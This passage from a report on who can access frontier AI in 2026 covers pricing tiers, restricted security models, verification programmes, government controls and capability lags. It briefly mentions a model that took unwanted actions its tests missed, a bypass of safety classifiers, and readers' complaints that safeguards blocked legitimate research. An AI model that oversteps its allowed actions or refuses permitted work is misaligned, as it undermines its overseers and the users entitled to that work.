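- repeated input: 1.8 × $0.40 = $0.72
- output: 0.2 × $40 = $8.00

The total is $10.72, or about $236 over the month. On Sol it is $2.68, or about $59. Output now makes up three-quarters of the cost, so an agent becomes much cheaper only if it reads a lot and writes little.

The price of a token is also a poor guide to the price of a finished job, because models use different numbers of tokens to do the same work. GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens cost 20 percent less than its predecessor's. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, the new model scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures that Rojas reports. Cheaper caching may account for some of the difference. OpenAI says the new model also uses fewer output tokens on demanding tasks.

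At the full $24 per task, a $20 ChatGPT Plus subscription is cheaper than the API if its allowance covers one such Astra task a month, and a $200 plan is cheaper if it covers nine. Subscriptions are therefore often cheaper for one person, and the API matters to those who want more than any subscription allows. OpenAI's heaviest internal user, at 100 billion tokens a month, would pay $40,000 at Astra's standard rates even if every token were cached input, and $800,000 if it were all new input. The largest gaps in usage are between people with a subscription and organisations with a budget, and lists of monthly plans don't show these gaps.

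### Paying for speed

Buyers who can wait pay less. OpenAI takes 30 percent off eligible background requests that it may complete within two hours, and 40 percent off if it has eight. Fast mode costs twice the standard rate. A still quicker service called Ultrafast costs three times the standard rate for GPT-6.2 Astra until the end of February 2027, and six times from March. Before any caching discount, the tokens in the $24 task then cost:

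| Service | Cost |
|---|---|
| Background, within eight hours | $14.40 |
| Background, within two hours | $16.80 |
| Standard | $24 |
| Fast | $48 |
| Ultrafast, to February 28, 2027 | $72 |
| Ultrafast, from March 1, 2027 | $144 |

From March, the fastest service will cost ten times as much as the slowest for the same tokens from the same model. The discount for waiting is more useful for processing a batch of separate documents than for running an agent, which often can't start one step until it has the result of the previous one.

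OpenAI launched Ultrafast on only one of ChatGPT's individual plans, the $500 one, and buying credits on a cheaper plan did not unlock it. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted Ultrafast work against the plan's allowance at eight times the standard rate, so a subscriber who used only Ultrafast could do about an eighth as much work.

Speed is probably the least worrying of the three differences for most people, who wait a few extra minutes at most. It could matter a lot where the first to finish gets the profit, as in trading on news.

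### How Fable stayed in some subscriptions

What an AI subscription includes can change quickly. For a limited time in the summer of 2026, Anthropic let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Claude Fable 5, its best public model, at no extra cost. It then planned to remove the model from its subscriptions and charge for it by the token. People on $100 and $200 plans would have had to pay extra to use it.

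Just before the promotion ended on July 19, Anthropic changed course and made Fable 5 a permanent part of the Max plans and premium Team seats from July 20, again for up to half of the weekly limits. $20 Pro subscribers and standard Team users had to pay for the model with pay-as-you-go credits, and Anthropic gave them a one-time credit of $100. At Fable 5's price of $10 and $50 per million tokens, the agent task above would have cost $30, so the credit covered three such tasks.

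In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026), Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, attributes the original plan to concerns about computing capacity. He attributes the reversal to competition, mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and perhaps from Kimi 3, made by the Chinese developer Moonshot. Few people would pay Anthropic $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without its best model when a rival's subscription included its own flagship.

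The timing supports this, since OpenAI's $20 plan already included GPT-5.6 Sol that month. But Willison is inferring it from the two companies' offers, and Anthropic might have done the same if it had found more chips, or if subscribers had used Fable less than it feared. Competition also doesn't explain why Anthropic left out its $20 Pro plan, because the pressure should have been strongest at that price, where OpenAI was offering its flagship. A company short of capacity might well exclude Pro, which has many customers who each pay little, and so might a company that wanted to give those customers a reason to upgrade. The case is fair evidence that a rival can stop a developer from closing a tier to customers who pay $100, but weak evidence that a rival can make the developer open it to everyone.

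Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* applies the same division to the later models Fable 5.1 and 5.2, apart from short launch offers. Access can also differ within a workplace. A standard Team seat costs $25 a month and a premium seat $125, according to AI Toolbox, so two colleagues may have different models because their manager thought the extra $100 was justified for only one of them. At companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plans, Fable 5.2 stays off until an administrator switches it on.

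### The same price on different incomes

A price that some people can easily afford excludes others who earn less. The following table uses four round monthly incomes, chosen as illustrations rather than as the averages of particular countries. The last column is the cost of one $24 Astra task per working day.

| Monthly income | $20 plan | $200 plan | Daily agent task, $528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.4% | 4% | 11% |
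| $1,500 | 1.3% | 13% | 35% |
| $500 | 4% | 40% | 106% |
| $200 | 10% | 100% | 264% |

For someone earning $5,000 a month, a $200 monthly plan takes 4% of income, a noticeable expense that a professional can justify if it saves a few hours. Almost no one earning $500 a month can afford that plan, and even the $20 plan takes 4% of their income.

Sellers do little to adjust their prices to what buyers can afford. Anthropic charges different prices for Claude Pro in different regions but has no standing discounts on its individual plans, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*. Paying for a year of Claude Pro in advance cuts the price from $240 to $200, but only people with $200 to spare can do this. API prices are in dollars and don't vary with the buyer's income. OpenAI adds 10 percent for processing in a chosen region, which some organisations outside the United States may need to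 keep their data in their own country.

A poor user can still get some access to the best models. At 16 cents to summarize a 10,000-token report, $5 buys about thirty summaries from one of the strongest models on sale. The buyer needs a way to pay online and software that can use the API, and many people have neither. For people who have both, low income limits the quantity of frontier AI they can use far more than its quality. They can occasionally ask a hard question of the same model a bank uses, but they can't afford to have it work for them all day.

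Paying by the token may also discourage use that people could afford. Donner found that people who use the internet on prepaid phones "dip and sip", watching their remaining balance, and expects many AI users to do the same. Someone on a flat plan can try an idea that will probably fail, because it costs nothing extra until the allowance runs out. Someone who pays for each attempt has to decide beforehand whether it is worth the money, which is hard for a beginner who doesn't know what the model can do.

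## Models reserved for approved customers and for their developers

Most customers could not buy some of the strongest models of 2026 at any price. Anthropic and OpenAI offered these models only to organisations they had approved, and the US government sometimes had a say in the choice. Developers had held models back before. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages, partly for fear that people would use it for disinformation, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. In February 2026, OpenAI started a pilot programme for computer-security work, described in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

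### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead it gave access to the members of a new programme for finding and fixing software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners. Ten were companies: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the bank JPMorganChase. The eleventh was the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

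Anthropic's reason for restricting access was that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, which would make it as useful to attackers as to defenders. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic said it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

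Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free credit for the partners to start with. Beyond that credit, the price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, more than three times what Anthropic's top models cost in December.

A week later, OpenAI offered its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to a wider group of users. Those who went through more identity checks got more powerful capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

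On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations whose software would be catastrophic to lose, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

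That brought the total to about 200. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, so the programme had by then reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

### The same model with two sets of safeguards

On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, and Anthropic sold them at the same price, but their safeguards differ. Fable 5 has classifiers that automatically pass risky questions to a weaker model, at that time Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 came without the security classifiers. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 percent of Fable sessions never switched to the weaker model.

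In April, only approved customers could use Anthropic's strongest model. From June, a law firm or a games studio could use practically the same model as a Glasswing partner, and customers needed approval only to use it without restrictions in a few dangerous fields. The later versions follow the same pattern. On a test of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The difference in hacking is deliberately large. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive hacking tasks with the switch to Opus turned off, the classifiers kept the model from making any progress.

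### The US government's part

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. The order included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

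The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned worldwide on July 1, after a 19-day absence. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the other Mythos partners, including those abroad, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

OpenAI also restricted access to its next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, at first. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), dated June 26, OpenAI said that the government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government who they were. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving customers one by one. After a 13-day preview, OpenAI opened Sol to everyone on July 9, once the administration had approved a broad release (Quartz, 2026).

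OpenAI objected to the government deciding on access as a long-term default, arguing that this keeps the best tools from ordinary users and from the people who defend computer systems. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe release but wanted a transparent process set out in law. RUSI raises a similar concern about transparency in the executive order of June 2, under which companies can choose to show certain models to the US government before anyone else. The capability threshold for these models is classified, so outsiders can't judge whether officials apply it fairly.

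### Getting approved in December

Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for Mythos through three levels of Anthropic's verification programme. This table draws on the December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
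| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, longer at present |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

All three levels include Mythos 5.2. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain protections, such as logins that need more than a password.

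Red Team Access has much stricter requirements. Every applicant needs background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. A company with its own team of testers must also document its security programme, for example with a current certificate, and prove the team's skill. A firm that tests other companies' systems can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can apply if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for Specialized Access. The original Glasswing members moved to this level without a new review for current models.

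Biologists apply through a separate programme, because approval for security work leaves the biology safeguards in place.

OpenAI has two levels of approved access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. With Blue, several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, refuse less security work, but the newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its normal safeguards. Red relaxes the safeguards on Astra too and adds GPT-5.6 Cyber, which is trained for security work. Customers need a further approval to use the stronger GPT-6 Cyber. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

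In April, OpenAI was the more open of the two companies, but by December this had partly reversed. An independent researcher with Anthropic's lowest level of approval could then use its strongest model with relaxed safeguards, while OpenAI's lowest level did not give the same access to OpenAI's strongest model.

### How approval and price interact

Customers must be approved and must also pay. OpenAI says that no contract or purchase can guarantee access to Daybreak, and Anthropic does not give anyone on its free plan access to Mythos. But Mythos 5.2 now costs the same per token as the public model, Fable 5.2.

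Prices have fallen steeply since April, so a rise in price can't explain who was left out. An agent task that reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000 would have cost $75 on Mythos Preview ($50 for input and $25 for output). The same task cost $30 on Mythos 5 and costs $24 on Mythos 5.2.

The ordinary price tiers still apply after approval. A verified researcher on the $20 Claude plan has to buy credits to use Mythos, while the $100 and $200 plans include it in their Fable allowance. Two researchers with the same approval can therefore do very different amounts of work with the model, depending on their plan.

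The companies subsidise some defenders. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to this, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a fund the company set up with $35 million in credits for open-source security. Such credits help only those who also get approval. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits and open-source maintainers to express interest but warns that doing so does not guarantee funding or access to a model.

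Applicants also have to pay for the security measures that approval requires. If the measures for Red Team Access cost $60,000 a year whatever the firm's size, a firm that fills all 75 places would pay $800 per person, while one with four testers would pay $15,000. The real cost surely varies with the firm's size, but probably not in proportion to it.

### Small firms, universities and foreign organisations

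The first admissions favoured large firms. That is hard to avoid if the aim is to protect as many people as possible, since a repair to Linux or Amazon's cloud protects millions of users who never applied for access. Such repairs do less for a small company that writes its own software, which has to wait for access while its larger competitors search their code for flaws.

By December, small defenders had more ways to get access. Besides the route for individuals, a small organisation can have someone else use the model on its behalf. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets approved security firms build its cyber models into the products and services they sell. One partner is the consultancy Accenture (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*). A hospital without its own testers may gain more from such a service than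 from the model itself, though it then depends on a second company for access and pays that company too.

Anthropic also offers Mythos inside Claude Security, its code-scanning product. Business customers can run scans with it but receive only certain results, such as a flaw or a suggested repair, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. They get much of the defensive benefit without being able to ask the model to carry out an attack.

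Universities can apply to Anthropic as organisations, and their researchers can apply as individuals. But for Red Team Access, Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from companies' own testing teams, testing firms and government teams. A university laboratory that studies attacks fits none of these categories well.

Foreign organisations have been able to join since at least June. Axios reported that OpenAI has partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions. But a foreign applicant for Anthropic's highest level must pass a review involving the US government, and the June order showed that the government can cut off people Anthropic has already approved.

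Neither company gives acceptance rates on its programme page, so it is hard to tell how far the programmes favour large or American applicants in practice. Published examples are mostly success stories, such as that of the security company ArmorCode, which Anthropic accepted in August (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*).

### Security and the choice of winners

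The security case for restricting access is that attackers can move faster than defenders. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to find the flaw, confirm it, write a repair and get users to install it. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. If everyone had received the unrestricted model in April, attackers could have used it to search for the same flaws before they were repaired.

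Approval also makes misuse easier to trace. Anthropic knows who the users are and normally keeps their traffic for 30 days to look for abuse. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. Some independent observers, including Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found the case for a restriction convincing.

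The head start was short, though. Eighty days after Glasswing launched, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol and reported that it was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while using about a third of the output tokens. OpenAI's safeguards still limited what ordinary users could do with Sol. RUSI also objects that the attention to frontier models may distract organisations from basic measures, such as proper login controls and resistance to phishing.

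The complaint about fairness concerns who chooses. In June, RUSI accepted that there are good reasons for tiers, including the vetting of experts, but asked who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what an excluded organisation can do about it. Anthropic has since partly answered these questions. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* gives several possible reasons for refusal: Anthropic may be unable to verify the organisation, the organisation's main business may not be defence against attacks, or a government might be able to force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

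The criteria still leave a lot to judgment. An applicant with all the listed evidence may be refused. It can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic's page mentions no independent appeal, and the company may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. One of OpenAI's criteria is the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. This is a sensible way to allot a scarce tool, but a firm with thousands of clients will meet that criterion more easily than a newcomer.

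The strongest evidence that a seller's choices can skew competition comes from scanning products. Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security before October. Under its October rules, other approved companies could register their interest in selling a scanner built on the programme's models, but could not yet apply to do so. By December, Anthropic was accepting applications for products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers, and decisions took about a week. Other security firms' products therefore had to wait while Anthropic's was already on sale. An innocent explanation is that Anthropic can control what its own scanner reveals but had to work out how to check everybody else's. Whatever the motive, the delay would have helped Anthropic's product. This is more direct evidence than Besanson's rough estimate of what Anthropic stood to gain from withholding Mythos Preview.

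Early access can also bring prestige. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* describes "a hierarchy inside the hierarchy" in which preview users and insiders rank above people who only pay.

### Models that only the developer uses

Developers' own staff get the earliest access to models, and outsiders learn about it mainly from what the companies choose to publish. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its staff had been using a model trained to work on one task for a very long time. Access was tiered even inside the company, since only some employees had the model at any point. OpenAI had used it for mathematics, including the work that led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*). The company paused access after the model took unwanted actions that its tests had not caught. According to OpenAI's *Safety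 and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company built new tests from these failures, added monitoring of the model's conduct over a whole task, and gave users more ability to see and control what the model did before it let a limited group use the model again.

Anthropic has used abilities it restricts for its own scientific research. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Meanwhile, Anthropic's protein designers were working with Mythos 5, which they said sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. They obtained strong candidates for nine of the 14 proteins they targeted, and the company went on to investigate them. Anthropic planned to give some outside biologists access within weeks, and it later changed Fable's safeguards to block far fewer harmless questions. For a time, though, Anthropic was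 doing research in the same field as the biologists whose access to the model it controlled.

How long staff use a model before release is hard to establish. Anthropic said in April that it had been finding flaws with Mythos Preview over "the past few weeks", and some partners had already had the model for several weeks. Another 63 days passed before the public could use a model of that class, with safeguards. If "the past few weeks" means three, Anthropic's staff were at least twelve weeks ahead of the public, a lead that matters more the faster models improve. It could have been longer, because neither launch announcement gives the date when employees first used the model. This is also only one case, and an unusual one, because Anthropic had decided against a general release of Mythos Preview.

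Some outsiders can test a new model before the public gets it. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised to give designated parts of the US government expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to have its own engineers work alongside the government's testers. This makes access less exclusive, since at least one outside body with power over the company can try the model. But Anthropic promised testing before a broad release, so the arrangement might not cover a model it never meant to release. The government is also both a customer for such models and a check on them, and the public can't see the model and often can't see the test results.

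## How long others wait for the same capability

Early access is an advantage only until other people can use something as good. The capability lag is the time between a few people first having a capability and a wider group being able to get it at a given price. Its length depends on which two groups are compared, what the wider group can pay, and the test used to judge whether two models are equal.

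The length of the wait depends on whose access starts the count. Amazon published the weights of its model Ergo on December 1, 2026, 175 days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which Ergo matched on one broad index. But Project Glasswing's partners had been using Claude Mythos Preview for at least 63 days before Fable 5 launched. If Mythos Preview was as good as Fable 5 on this index, Ergo's release came at least 238 days after the partners gained access to that level of capability, and longer after Anthropic's staff did.

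Few people own the hardware to run the largest open-weight models, so it also matters when smaller models catch up. In August 2025, the research institute Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year (*Open-weight models*).

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are a useful marker because a developer can't easily take them back once people have downloaded them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high as each major open-weight model to the day that open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

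| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with a score of 337, while Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. Kimi's lag had grown from 64 to 93 days by then, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. The table gives the lag on release days, when it is at a low point, so someone who relies on open-weight models is further behind on most days than the table shows.

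Epoch AI's own index shows a somewhat longer lag. In May, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by about that many points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so a lag that looks short in months can still be a large difference in ability. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April, a score of 151.6 with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. Some of this uncertainty probably affects all the models alike, so comparisons between them are probably more reliable than the range suggests.

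The same model can be level with the frontier on one test and months behind on another. In June, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, passed Fable 5 on the coding leaderboard Design Arena, according to Kimchi's company blog post *GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 on one leaderboard* (2026). Its lead was about 10 Elo points, which would mean winning about 51 percent of direct comparisons. On the broader Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*. Kimi K3's results also vary by test. Of the 35 benchmark results its developer, Moonshot, published, the model beat Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

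Lags tend to be longer on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests, on purpose or by accident. Lags can also be longer for specialised skills. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months in computer security for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its security index in October.

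A model that is half a year behind can still be dangerous. In another Epoch AI test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos could not have stopped anyone from doing this.

Extrapolating the lag is risky. In June, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* and projected that the gap would close on that date. Dborin doubted this projection because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a different index.

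### The falling price of a fixed capability

Free weights don't help people who can't afford the computing power to run them, so their wait also depends on how fast prices fall. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how the price of achieving a given benchmark score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on the market, and dropped any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one.

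The price of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell by a factor of 5.3 a year (90 percent confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5). On competition mathematics, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for software engineering was 4.7, but it is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. The rate also varied with difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7 for the lowest.

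Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year. It compared prices per token, while Gundlach and colleagues counted all the tokens used to complete a test. The difference matters because newer models often write far more tokens while they reason. Epoch AI's data also went back further, to years when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Gundlach and colleagues' lower figures are the better guide to what a user pays for a finished job.

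These rates imply very different waits. The following table shows how long someone who can pay only $2.40 would have to wait for an agent task that costs $24 today, if the price keeps falling at each rate.

| Yearly fall in price | Wait until the task costs $2.40 |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 52 months |
| 5 times | 17 months |
| 10 times | 12 months |
| 31 times | 8 months |

The best model available does not get cheaper in the same way, because it keeps changing. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. If the price of a given amount of computation falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the record score costs ten times as much as before. Prices per token diverge in a similar way, but less sharply. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that they halved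 every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but showed almost no trend for flagships.

Someone with a fixed budget can fall further behind the best model even as each capability gets cheaper. Suppose the best model costs $10 per task this year and the price of any given capability falls to a fifth each year. If next year's best model also costs $10, a person who can spend $10 per task can use it immediately. If it costs $30, that person waits about eight months for its price to fall to $10. If the best model the year after costs $90, the wait is more than 16 months.

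This may not happen, because running costs at the frontier sometimes fall, as they did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI also argues that high running costs do not last, because the price of any given ability drops quickly. Gundlach and colleagues found that on competition mathematics, models with a 10-cent budget matched models with a one-dollar budget from about three months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, however, progress stalled for models under a fixed cost limit, and about half of the overall improvement was associated with higher spending.

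### What a delay costs as models improve

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

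On this trend, the length of tasks a model can manage doubles every 3.6 months, so a user who is m months behind has a model that manages tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(m ÷ 3.6). Six months is 6 ÷ 3.6 = 1.67 doublings, or a factor of about 3.2. If the frontier model manages 27-hour tasks, a model six months behind manages tasks of about 8.5 hours. The last column uses the older doubling time of seven months, which METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025.

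| Months behind | Tasks shorter by | Task length | Shorter by, at the older rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 27 hours | – |
| 3 | 1.8 times | 15 hours | 1.3 times |
| 6 | 3.2 times | 8.5 hours | 1.8 times |
| 12 | 10 times | 2.7 hours | 3.3 times |

A three-month delay now leaves users about as far behind the frontier as a six-month delay did at the older rate of progress. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to put the lag of open models at about 4.4 months, and calculated that frontier models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. That figure assumes that the length of tasks frontier models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the same lag means frontier models can handle tasks 2.3 times as long.

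The absolute lengths of these horizons are very uncertain. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but work inside companies is messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at an 80 percent success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratio between a leading and a trailing model would stay the same if real work shortened both horizons by the same factor, but nobody has shown that it does.

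The time horizon also covers only part of what people use AI for, since METR's tasks are largely about software. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A longer horizon may therefore matter little in work that depends on judgment. It also matters little to someone whose tasks take two hours. A user with a weaker model can sometimes split a 27-hour job into four parts and check each one.

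### Five sources of a gap

*Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, compares the staff of leading AI developers with outside safety researchers, auditors and similar groups, and calls for the outsiders to have equal access. It lists five reasons why outsiders may have weaker AI, starting with the one it expects to matter most.

The first is non-release, where the developer never offers its best model to outsiders. The essay's author gave roughly a 10 percent chance that the Mythos generation would be the last that almost anyone could buy. That has not happened, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models to the public. The author also thought that AI able to outdo human AI researchers would probably stay inside the companies until they had built superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). It is too early to test that forecast.

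The second is delay, when staff use a model for months before its release. The author expected delays to grow as governments became more involved and models needed more vetting. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol lasted only 13 days, but that does not show how long OpenAI's staff had the model beforehand.

Safeguards come third. The author thought they would matter little, partly because checking customers' identities could solve the problem. Several readers disagreed. One reported that security safeguards had become a huge obstacle to research on controlling AI systems, and another said that Fable often blocked strategic and conceptual work unrelated to hacking. These reports are good evidence that a safeguard can weaken a model for legitimate users, though they come from a few people in one field.

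The fourth source is cost and usage limits. The author expects frontier models to become more expensive but believes philanthropists could pay for outside researchers' access if developers sold it without a markup. Most small firms have no such backers. The last source is customisation. A developer can train its model further on its own tasks, while outsiders may have to use the standard version. The author expects this to matter least, since training for one kind of work usually helps with others. One reader objected that researchers who study AI models, rather than just use them, need to retrain them and look inside them.

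The essay then estimates how much a delay would disadvantage those who wait. The figures below are a forecast from the AI Futures model, which simulates how AI might speed up its own development. They show how many times faster software research would go with AI than without it.

| Date | With the best internal model | With a model 3 months behind | With a model 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
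| June 2028 | 2.8 times | 2 times (uncertain) | 1.5 times (uncertain) |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

In June 2028, insiders would work 1.4 times as fast as outsiders who are three months behind. Eleven months later, with the same delay, they would work about 20 times as fast.

The same delay leaves people further behind as progress accelerates. If capability doubles every six months, someone six months behind always has half the leader's capability. If the pace rises to two doublings in six months, that share falls to a quarter, and at four doublings it falls to a sixteenth.

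Some evidence suggests acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. But outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Going from a doubled pace to a 1,700-fold speed-up in under three years is also an enormous extrapolation. Naam found that the tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI lengthened far more slowly from June to October than such forecasts predict. According to the essay, the table probably overstates the gap for outsiders, because many of them do work that AI speeds up less than software research.

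### Why cheap models might catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They argue that spending more on a model brings smaller and smaller improvements, so cheap models will eventually be almost as good as expensive ones.

They measure loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Some of this error is unavoidable. In their formula, each tenfold increase in computing removes about 30 percent of the remaining avoidable error. If a model starts with 100 units of avoidable error, the first tenfold increase removes 30 units, the second 21 and the third about 15.

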